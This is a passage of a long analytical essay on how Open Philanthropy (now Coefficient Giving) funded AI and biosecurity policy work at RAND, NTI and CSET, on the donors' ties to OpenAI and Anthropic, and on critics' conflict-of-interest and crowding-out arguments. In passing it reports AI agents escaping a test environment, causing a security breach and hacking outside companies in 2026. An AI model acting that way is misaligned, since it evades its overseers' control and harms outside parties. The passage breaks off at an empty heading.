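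Matheny had recommended something like this arrangement years earlier. In a 2017 speech at an effective altruism forum, when he was working for the intelligence research agency IARPA, he said that there was "low-hanging fruit" in government jobs and that even fairly junior officials could have great influence. He said his listeners could also influence the government from outside, as contractors or think tank experts. A former Defense Department official told Fox News that Matheny had since placed people who share his views in such positions. RAND's spokesperson replied that Matheny wants a wide range of views and encourages talented young people to enter public service. The speech is good evidence that he saw expert advice as a way to change policy, but weaker evidence about who wrote what in 2023. He gave it before Open Philanthropy had funded either CSET or his work at RAND.

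Personal ties between RAND and the government also make it harder to establish who approached whom. Alstott's former colleagues were still at the White House, so a request from "policymakers" could have been a call from a friend who knew what he would recommend. Hassan introduced him to the subcommittee as both a RAND scientist and an expert for the National Science Foundation, so he had a role in government while he was at RAND. Greg McKelvey also moved from the White House to RAND, within a month of the order.

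The officials' original requests, RAND's drafts, and timesheets showing which account paid for the work would help clarify RAND's role. Cruz asked for some of this information. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), he gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in detail and to name everyone there who had advised the government on the order, along with anyone whose pay for work at RAND had come from another organization since January 2021. He also asked about meetings. Full answers would show who paid and who attended, but they might not show whether officials would have written much the same provisions without RAND. The long history of DNA screening suggests that they could have done so for the screening provisions.

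### The House committee and NIST

The executive order directed NIST to write guidelines for testing AI models, so people worried about RAND's influence on the order began to ask about its influence on NIST as well. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee, where Matheny had testified as an expert witness six months earlier, wrote to the agency. They questioned how NIST was carrying out its new duties and how research from outside groups might affect its work, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023), which treated RAND as the main example.

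Much of the letter was about the quality of the science. According to a WIRED article republished by AIPressRoom, the members wrote that AI experts had "significant disagreement" over how to measure or even define safety problems. When experts disagree like this, a standards agency that relies on a few outside groups risks turning one group's assumptions into a national standard, even if nobody has a financial interest in the result. The same risk applies to tests for biological dangers, which researchers were designing in quite different ways.

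A NIST spokesperson said the agency would respond "through the appropriate channels". On December 19, NIST asked outside experts and companies for advice on how to evaluate AI models, giving groups with other views a chance to be heard. WIRED could not tell whether the letter had prompted the request.

### After the order's repeal

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending the requirement that developers report on their models. His advisers had criticized AI licensing and what they saw as excessive safety rules. However, Fortune (2026) reported that by May 2026 the administration was preparing to adopt some oversight because of national security concerns.

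The order that followed, Executive Order 14409, includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's. Its cybersecurity provisions expand voluntary government oversight of the most advanced models but do not require licensing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In June 2026 the commerce secretary went further by imposing export controls on the AI company Anthropic, "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could later reach other companies, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Something like Alstott's licensing idea had therefore reached the executive branch after three years. But the order's provisions were about hacking, so the change is poor evidence that officials had accepted the argument about biological weapons.

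Policy on DNA screening was much steadier. In May 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, and told his staff to strengthen the Biden administration's 2024 screening framework. NTI welcomed these provisions and asked for incentives for suppliers to comply. But it warned that other parts of the order endangered research that protects Americans from biological threats.

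Two months later, the administration's AI Action Plan called for federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers, and for the government to enforce this requirement rather than rely on suppliers' assurances. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers, and that the government test AI models for national security risks, including biological ones. NTI had recommended prioritizing safeguards on AI and biology in response to the administration's request for comments on the plan, according to NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum*. A RAND spokesperson told Fox News that RAND had also analyzed parts of the plan, including biosecurity and AI evaluations. RAND may have done this analysis after the plan was published.

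On November 5, 2026, the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a stricter policy. It came 15 months late, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, and will take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must then buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the lab) from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has checked, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. Apart from limited offline use, benchtop synthesizers must run only jobs authorized by an approved screening program. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

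For federally funded buyers, this is very close to what Alstott recommended in 2023, including the checks on customers, the coverage of benchtop machines and the length of 50. Nothing in Biden's order was as close. NTI also called for mandatory screening in 2023, and CSET's Murdick favored screening. The Johns Hopkins center made no recommendation on it then, but one of its researchers now supports enforceable requirements.

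In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), that researcher, Melissa Hopkins, attributes the policy's momentum to bipartisan national security concerns, industry support, and biosecurity incidents. She also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. She recommends using the government's purchasing power and aligning American rules with international standards. Foreign suppliers that want American customers might then adopt screening without a treaty.

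NTI wants Congress to extend the policy to privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could do this, and NTI has urged their sponsors to merge them and aim for enactment early in 2027. The merged bill would have the Commerce Department write binding rules within a year and NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Coefficient Giving offered to fund this kind of open advocacy in its 2026 call for proposals. Major American DNA companies have endorsed legislation that would cover the whole US market. They have their own reason to support it, since they already pay for screening and compete with suppliers that don't.

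## The donors' financial ties to AI companies

Critics say Open Philanthropy's donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, could profit from strict AI rules. They gave early support to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and such rules might protect those companies from smaller rivals. American DNA companies could similarly profit from the screening rules they support. Most of the donors' ties that critics listed in 2023 have since ended or changed. But Anthropic's stock market listing has created a new tie, because many nonprofits now hope for money from its shareholders.

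### The grant to OpenAI

Moskovitz had a business connection to OpenAI's chief executive before Open Philanthropy first funded OpenAI. In 2016 Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million in general support for OpenAI over three years. The donors received no shares because OpenAI was still a nonprofit, but they got a board seat for Holden Karnofsky. He was to oversee safety and governance work with one other director and planned to visit about once a week.

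Open Philanthropy (2017) expected this partnership to do more good than the money. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had replied with the larger proposal. It thought that if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only worked on the risks. The grant was therefore a donor's attempt to influence an AI developer, while critics fear that developers influence donors. But a donor with a board seat may also come to share the developer's outlook.

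Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates for a partnership, largely because of its technical advisers' views. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant.

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. Helen Toner of CSET, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year and was one of the directors who briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as the organization became more of a business, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

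### Anthropic's early backers

Three of the largest donors to AI safety put money into Anthropic. The Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also invested in that round and became a non-voting board observer. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX bought a stake too, and its bankruptcy estate sold that stake, roughly 8% of the company, for a reported $884 million in 2024, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

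Two people who made or received grants also had formal roles at Anthropic in 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, was one of Anthropic's four directors. He or a colleague on his team recommended most of Open Philanthropy's AI grants to RAND. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, but directors owe their company loyalty whether or not they own shares.

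In September 2023 Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. Trustees hold no Anthropic equity. RAND told Politico that it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". He was a trustee on October 30, when President Biden signed an executive order that RAND's researchers had helped to draft. The order would regulate Anthropic, to which Matheny had a duty as a trustee. He left the trust in December, and Anthropic said this was to preempt conflicts with RAND's policy work.

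| Tie | When | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | 2017, for three years | Ended |
| Karnofsky on OpenAI's board | 2017–2021 | Ended |
| Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares | From 2021 | Given to an unnamed nonprofit in early 2025 |
| Muehlhauser on Anthropic's board | Held the seat in 2023 | Ended |
| Matheny on Anthropic's trust | Sept.–Dec. 2023 | Ended |
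| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president | Engaged by 2017, married by 2023 | Continues; he also works at Anthropic |

No one from Coefficient Giving was on Anthropic's board in October 2026. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the Amodeis held two of the seven seats, an investors' representative held one, and the trust's three appointees were the business executives Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. One seat was vacant. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, according to the online profile *Holden Karnofsky*. He is not on the boards of the two entities that employ most of Coefficient Giving's staff.

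The family tie mattered most in the years just after 2021, when Karnofsky helped lead a major funder of AI policy groups while his wife was a founder of an AI company. Moskovitz could give away his own shares, but that would not remove the private wealth involved in this tie. None of the published reasons for the RAND or CSET grants suggests that the tie affected a decision, but the funder had stopped publishing such relationships by default in August 2017.

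Coefficient Giving's current *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires employees who investigate grants to keep a list of relevant relationships and financial interests and update it at least once a year. The legal team can require them to inform the people approving a grant, bring in an independent reviewer, or withdraw. Employees may not trade shares on a restricted list. The funder also discourages them from joining nonprofit boards, partly because a director's duty of loyalty can clash with their job. The same reasoning would apply to the company board seat that Muehlhauser once held. The policy covers employees' private interests, but the main complaint in 2023 was about the donors' own shares.

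### The stake, the listing and the pledges

In early 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna transferred those shares to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from a sale. The Washington Examiner wrote that the stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million and that it went to Moskovitz's "charity". The nonprofit's identity is the most important missing fact about the couple's present connection to Anthropic, but Levine would not disclose it to the New York Times. The shares will probably fund grants that Coefficient Giving recommends if the nonprofit was Good Ventures, but they may not if it was an unrelated organization.

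The stake was worth billions by November 19, 2026, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company raised $81.3 billion from the listing and $26 billion from a private sale of shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, but by November 28 it had fallen by around 40%, to closer to $1 trillion.

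Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, so the founders' shares were worth about $140 billion in total. If the founders own equal amounts, Daniela Amodei would keep about $4 billion after her donation. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

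Anthropic is also setting aside 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, for a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) says the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic will decide what it supports. Anthropic ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but the fund might still be able to support a think tank that studies AI policy.

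Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that do important work on AI safety and biosecurity. In October 2026, to prevent future conflicts of interest, it committed to normally giving any equity from these investments straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. The purpose is to keep its AI policy work "credibly independent", according to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Including biosecurity companies was sensible because an investor in DNA screening software, for example, would gain from a law that made screening mandatory.

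The promise covers equity that Coefficient Giving receives from now on, so it does not appear to apply to the Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought in 2021. It also leaves Coefficient Giving with an indirect interest in the donated shares. Coefficient Giving already gives the malaria charity large sums, including its biggest grant ever in August 2026. If the shares do well, the charity will need less from Coefficient Giving, which could spend the difference elsewhere. This is a much weaker incentive than owning the shares, and the charity doesn't expect cash from them for some time.

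### The conflict-of-interest argument

Politico assembled most of the argument in 2023 from interviews with critics, including Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It goes as follows:

1. Grantees stress that people could misuse advanced AI to cause a catastrophe.
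2. Lawmakers who fear a catastrophe are more likely to require licenses or safety tests.
3. Licenses and tests favor large AI companies, because smaller ones struggle to comply.
4. The donors own shares in a large AI company, so they gain when their grantees persuade lawmakers.

Senator Ted Cruz made a blunter version of the charge in 2024, when he wrote letters that named Moskovitz and accused large AI companies of advancing an "anti-competitive agenda" from inside the Biden administration.

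Many grantees stress catastrophic risks, but the grantees don't all agree. Levine said the funder supports many people who "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". RAND's red-team study and the CSET director's Senate testimony are some evidence for this. CSET's spokesperson also pointed to colleagues who work on harms from today's AI. Still, a shareholder could profit from the advocacy of a few influential grantees even if many others disagreed.

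The link between biological danger and licensing is weaker. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security recommended licensing, as Matheny and Alstott did, but NTI and the Johns Hopkins center asked only for tests. DNA screening, the biological proposal that has advanced furthest, imposes costs on DNA suppliers and their customers and has no obvious commercial benefit for Anthropic.

People disagree most about whether licensing would help large AI companies. Raji argued that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime and that it would entrench "existing monopolies". Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs "specifically for companies that already have vast resources", and that start-ups and independent researchers would avoid them because they build less dangerous systems.

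The answer depends on where the government sets the threshold. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million. A smaller company that is exempt has a small advantage, as Levine said. But once it tries to build a model above the threshold, it must pay a cost that barely affects its larger rivals, which is Raji's point. Licensing could therefore help small companies that stay small while protecting the leaders from serious challengers.

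Anthropic's public position didn't fit the theory very well. In June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", while Altman supported it. Something close to licensing arrived in June 2026, in the form of export controls on Anthropic. The company has more openly supported the limits on chip exports to China that Buchanan worked on in the White House.

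A better candidate for a rule that would favor Anthropic is liability for companies that release a model's weights, as the researchers who ran the Llama 2 hackathon proposed. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so the rule would mainly hurt its competitors. One of them was Meta, formerly Facebook, which made Llama 2. Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune came mostly from Facebook, so if they still owned much Meta stock in 2023, the proposal could have cost them more than they stood to gain through Anthropic.

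The claim about share ownership was true in 2023, when RAND received its first large gifts and advised the White House on the executive order. The couple still personally owned the Anthropic stake. Moskovitz told Politico that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work", but the transfer did not happen until 2025. His promise is a fair answer to the accusation of greed, and he was already worth nearly $19 billion, but neither fact removes the conflict of interest, which exists whether or not anyone acts on it.

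The Anthropic shares cannot explain Open Philanthropy's early funding. Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, and it had funded biosecurity at Johns Hopkins and launched CSET before Anthropic existed. Moskovitz has also criticized the company, despite having invested in it. In November 2026 he said, "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." A shareholder hoping for a higher price would not normally say this in the week of a listing, but by then Moskovitz no longer stood to profit personally.

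Raji and Venkatasubramanian also described how AI companies could benefit without any licensing. If lawmakers spend their time on future catastrophes, they may neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, where new rules would affect products already on sale. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress might give AI only "one shot" before losing interest. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. The version of the argument without licensing is harder to test because companies would benefit from Congress not passing laws, and Congress may have had other reasons not to pass them.

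### Why charities may still care about the share price

A donor who gives shares to a charity can no longer profit from them, but the charity has more to spend when their price rises. Suppose a nonprofit owns Anthropic shares worth $5 billion at the first day's closing price and gives away 10% of their value each year. Its budget would be $500 million at that price and about $284 million after the company's value fell to $1 trillion.

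If one of the nonprofit's grantees proposed a rule that would have cut Anthropic's value by a tenth at that first closing price, the rule would cost the nonprofit $50 million a year in grants, and the grantee might lose some of its own funding. Everyone at both organizations therefore has a reason to hope that Anthropic does well, even though none of them owns shares.

It's unclear how far this applies to Coefficient Giving today, because the couple's old stake may or may not pay for its grants. But Reid wrote that the organization was spending faster on global health partly because it expected large increases in funding from Good Ventures and other donors. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, said in July 2026 that "we might grow a lot" but that he did not expect the organization to play an overwhelmingly dominant role.

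Much of the new money across philanthropy would come from AI companies. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away 10% a year would amount to $37 billion. According to TNW, her model projects almost $100 billion a year if the companies' valuations double and donors give a larger share, so the total depends heavily on share prices.

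TNW concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value. Its main example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that has a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving and helped investigate a serious security breach by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. TNW warned that if AI shares fell, money for such work would shrink just as the need for it grew. That would be true if an accident caused the fall, but there might be less need for scrutiny if shares fell because AI had stopped improving. Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune has paid for most of this work so far, so the work does not yet depend on Anthropic's shares as much as TNW suggested.

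Berger told an interviewer that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But a think tank that hopes for money from Anthropic's founders or employees has a reason to avoid offending them, whether or not Coefficient Giving is involved. Some people still criticize Anthropic publicly, though organizations that have decided to keep quiet would be much harder to find. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards group, said the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

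The effect on grants will probably begin in 2027, since many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until that spring. Donors may also be slow to give. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of equity and works with donor-advised fund providers such as Daffy. Some employees' gifts to AI or biosecurity policy groups through such funds may be as hard to trace as the one behind NTI's 2023 report.

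## Whether shared funding produced the shared view

Since 2023, critics on the left and the right have argued that Open Philanthropy's money changed what policymakers in Washington worry about. Some think it distracted lawmakers from harms that AI already causes. Others think it paid for a campaign to slow American AI companies. Most of these critics discuss AI risk in general and mention biological weapons only in passing, so their arguments need some adapting before they can be tested on the AI-bio threat narrative.

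### Crowding out

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher who warned that licensing would entrench large companies, attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. A month later she said the network's concern with speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing." Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University asked how likely the feared catastrophes were and how anyone could be certain. He compared the network to one that former Google executive Eric Schmidt had recently built in Washington, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

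They argue that congressional offices have few people who understand AI and little time for it. If a donor pays for many experts on catastrophic risk, those experts will fill the meetings, and a staffer who spends the week on pathogens may never get to software used in hiring. This can happen even if the experts are honest and right about the pathogens.

But total attention may not be fixed. Suppose Congress would have held ten hearings on AI without the network, all on present harms. If it holds thirty with the network and half are about catastrophe, the other fifteen are about present harms. That is five more than without the network, even though their share has halved. Neither Raji and Venkatasubramanian nor the people who answered them gave figures of this kind.

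Some evidence suggests that policymakers kept paying attention to present harms. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the AI ethics movement, which works on bias, transparency and similar problems, as unusually successful at getting policymakers' attention. Government documents on AI very often have long sections on ethics. But much of that success came before ChatGPT, so it can't show what happened after catastrophic risk became a popular subject. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is better evidence, because it covered much more than catastrophic risk.

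Critics of the network also had access to Congress. In late September 2023, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a Capitol Hill briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought this alliance was badly outmatched in money and organization, and she was probably right about the money. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, cites $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research focused on alignment, or making AI do what people intend.

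Crowding out is therefore most plausible for research and staffing, where a grant for one subject directly creates jobs in it. It is less plausible for legislation, and DNA screening, the biological proposal that has advanced furthest, uses little of the time or expertise that a law on biased software would need.

### A coordinated campaign

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the stronger accusation that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many ways besides their donors, so the gap is very weak evidence of what Open Philanthropy's money achieved.

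Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk and concluded that their movement was "top down" rather than grassroots. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that "leaders across the political spectrum" shared the organization's view that AI poses unprecedented risks, and that Open Philanthropy also funds work on AI's benefits. Roytburg pointed out that groups can use similar language without coordinating.

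Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, had a better reply to Sacks. He said most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not about the dangers that billionaires discuss. If donors had created the distrust, people would presumably worry more about those dangers.

That reply is now somewhat weaker. By September 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, according to a Politico poll cited in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). But AI agents had hacked outside companies that summer, which is a more obvious explanation for the public's concern than a decade of grants.

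The administration's attacks became much sharper that month, after leading AI executives called for slower development. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Emil Michael, a department under secretary, called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian," and Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the posts were part of a wider pro-AI campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. A Trump political adviser outside the White House also wrote a memo that circulated inside it. The memo said that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo,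 2026).

The Bull Moose Project makes the accusation in the most detail. It says donors use "captive think tanks" and fellowships to pursue their aims in the language of safety, and it reports that all of Dustin Moskovitz's $135 million in political donations went to Democrats. Horizon's fellows, however, have worked for both parties.

Political preferences have affected some grants, though. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, wrote about this online as lukeprog shortly before Republicans took control of the White House and Congress. He confirmed that Good Ventures, the founding couple's foundation, did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy." Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors instead, and Muehlhauser said promising projects were in short supply, not money. A commenter replied that the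 policy still gave organizations a strong reason not to work with the right. This is fairly good evidence that the donors' politics influence who receives their money, but the discussion did not concern biosecurity.

A campaign also requires a plan, and critics usually infer one from personal and financial ties. In the Stanford Review article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) examined an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Wang called the letter part of a "premeditated effort." Two nonprofits helped organize it, and Wang linked the leaders of one to effective altruism through their former jobs, political donations and forum accounts.

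Some of these links are weak. One leader had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but the leader worked there from 2024 to 2025, after FTX collapsed in 2022. The letter came out a week after OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment. People who already knew each other could have organized it in that time. To show that the letter was premeditated, Wang would need evidence of planning before the disclosure.

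For AI and biology, the coordination charge is most convincing as a warning about double counting, which can happen even if nobody plans it. In 2023 a senator could have heard about AI-assisted pathogens from a RAND scientist, a Johns Hopkins report, an NTI report and a fellow in the senator's own office. The same donor had supported all four, and Johns Hopkins had cited NTI. An official who knew this should have given their agreement less weight than agreement among four independent sources.

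The differences between the grantees' proposals are evidence against a common plan, although the grantees had certainly coordinated some events and studies.

### The preferences of the very rich

Critics on the left object more to the donors' power than to a hidden plan. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (New Republic, 2026), Gyauch-Lewis argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The Wired essay *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety* objects that "research priorities follow the funding." One of its examples is a workshop that offered $100,000 in prizes for the best papers, more than the essay's author had seen in any academic discipline.

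Adelstein answers that AI is dangerous whether or not rich people think so, and that their agreement "isn't an argument against it." This is logically correct, but it does not answer the complaint about power, because a few wealthy people can be right about pathogens and still have more say than anyone else over which dangers experts study. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, compared with $60 million from Longview. The imbalance would matter less if many other donors or governments paid for the same kind of work, as they do for vaccines.

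The complaint applies to most large foundations. It is also hard to act on, because if the donor stopped giving, some subjects would have almost no private money. New donors would help more, provided they did not take their advice from the current one.

### The defense and its difficulty

Defenders say that Open Philanthropy supplied expertise the government lacked, published its grants and left grantees free to reach their own conclusions. Each claim has support. Even critics accept that congressional offices were short of technical staff. Much of the criticism relied on the published grants, although the funder has since become less transparent. RAND, a grantee, published a study that found no significant benefit from chatbots.

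RAND and CSET say that donors don't influence their work. This claim is harder to assess, because staff may sincerely believe it and still choose topics partly with the next grant in mind.

The effective altruism movement's public reply in 2026 was mostly about its breadth. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said that it was false to equate the movement with AI safety and that global health had received much more money for years, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). That is a fair answer to people who call the movement a doomsday cult, but it isn't relevant to whether grants changed what RAND or NTI said, because a donor can spend most of its money on malaria and still dominate the funding of a small field.

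Open Philanthropy's own method of judging grants makes it difficult to argue that its grants had no influence. Effective altruists judge a grant by its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher who receives a grant while ten other teams pursue the same idea. Her grant may have achieved little, since one of those teams would probably have found the result anyway. By this standard, if RAND and NTI would have said the same things about AI at the same time and to the same audience without Open Philanthropy, the grants were largely wasted, which the funder presumably doesn't believe.

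The funder can reasonably claim to have changed how much work grantees did, or how well they did it, without changing their conclusions. Its staff probably mean this when they talk about independence. But more work on a subject also makes the subject more prominent, so the funder would still have some influence over public debate.

Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher and supporter of effective altruism who attended one of the movement's conferences in October 2026, made a much stronger claim. He told a reporter that without the movement's "pioneers" nobody would take AI safety very seriously today. Sacks would agree that the movement caused this concern, but not that it was a good thing.

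### What donors do to think tanks

Researchers have studied this kind of influence most closely in nuclear weapons policy. Egeland and Pelopidas (2022), in *No such thing as a free donation?*, looked at 45 leading foreign policy and defense think tanks, including RAND. They took the top 40 from each of two categories in a published ranking and dropped those with inadequate funding information. Donor lists and annual reports showed that 91% of the think tanks had support from governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence, and 58% had support from companies that help make nuclear weapons.

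Donor lists don't show what effect the money had, so in 2020 and 2021 Egeland and Pelopidas also interviewed nine current or former think tank staff and four people who managed grants for donors. They identified three kinds of influence from these interviews.

- *Censorship* was rare but did occur. One researcher said that a think tank had canceled a project under pressure from its main funder.
- *Self-censorship* was common. All but one or two of the staff said they had avoided topics or softened their language because of donors.
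- *Filtering* was probably the most important. Donors largely decided which people and questions got money in the first place, so analysts could say exactly what they believed and the debate would still favor the donors' views.

Selection can itself be a form of influence, because a donor can change what a field publishes without changing any expert's mind. Imagine 100 experts who each publish one paper a year, 30 of whom are worried about AI and biological weapons. If a donor pays 20 of those 30 to write three extra papers each, the worried experts' share of the papers rises from 30% to 56% (90 of 160), and a policymaker who reads the literature will think that most experts are worried.

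The study has important limits. Effectively every think tank in it took the money, so Egeland and Pelopidas had no unfunded group for comparison. Many think tanks did not publish the size of each donation, so they could not relate the amount of money to the degree of influence. Some interviewees recommended others, who may have shared their complaints. Egeland and Pelopidas said their evidence made the theory plausible but did not prove it. They also had a position on such funding, since their research program refuses money from nuclear weapons stakeholders, according to their article *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*.

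Weapons companies also differ from a foundation in that they can lose contracts if policy changes, whereas Open Philanthropy mainly had beliefs at stake, apart from its donors' shares in Anthropic. A donor with strong beliefs may be just as reluctant to fund work that disagrees with them, but Egeland and Pelopidas left the study of donors who want to change nuclear policy to later research. The Wilson Center has called the evidence that foundations succeed in spreading their ideas "often fragmentary."

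There is no known case of Open Philanthropy suppressing a grantee's work on AI and biology, but self-censorship would leave no public trace, and nobody appears to have interviewed these grantees anonymously about it. In the discussion with Muehlhauser, one commenter thought that publicly criticizing Moskovitz or Good Ventures could affect a group's chances of a grant, though he agreed that Open Philanthropy itself was happy to work with its critics. Muehlhauser posted examples of staff and grantees criticizing leading AI companies, but withdrew two because Open Philanthropy had never funded the publication involved. The examples are evidence of grantees' attitude to AI companies, but they don't show whether grantees feel free to criticize the donor.

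Filtering fits the evidence best. A 2024 estimate of biosecurity spending found hardly any philanthropic work specifically on AI and biology that effective altruism donors had not funded.

### How the AI safety field formed

Many people in AI safety held their views before Open Philanthropy could fund them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research group, began working on the dangers of advanced AI in 2005, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was studying existential risk in the same decade. Open Philanthropy started its AI program in 2016. Even so, Campos and Schiff say that "it is difficult to overstate the importance" of its money, which paid for the training of young researchers, supported new organizations and let the funder spread its strategic views. On their account, the money made common the ideas that some people in the field already held.

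*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community," a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines how the community grows through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In one example, a computer science student joins a club, reads a book about superintelligence, follows the forums, and chooses a career accordingly. Any selection for people who share the community's views has mostly happened before that student applies for a grant.

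They also explain how people can come to agree without anyone telling them to. Members read the same forums, compete for the same prizes and judge one another's forecasts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers who left academia for their own intellectual world may have lost some of academia's strengths. Outside review could be one of those strengths. The pseudonymous critic who noticed the missing control groups in the 2023 biological studies was outside this world, and did so after several of its organizations had cited the work.

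But neither study is about biosecurity, and most of the senior people at Johns Hopkins and NTI didn't take the student's path. They came from medicine, public health and national security, often before the AI safety movement existed. Ahmed and colleagues also deliberately left out parallel communities, such as AI ethics researchers, who may have forums and prizes that encourage agreement in much the same way.

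### Four explanations

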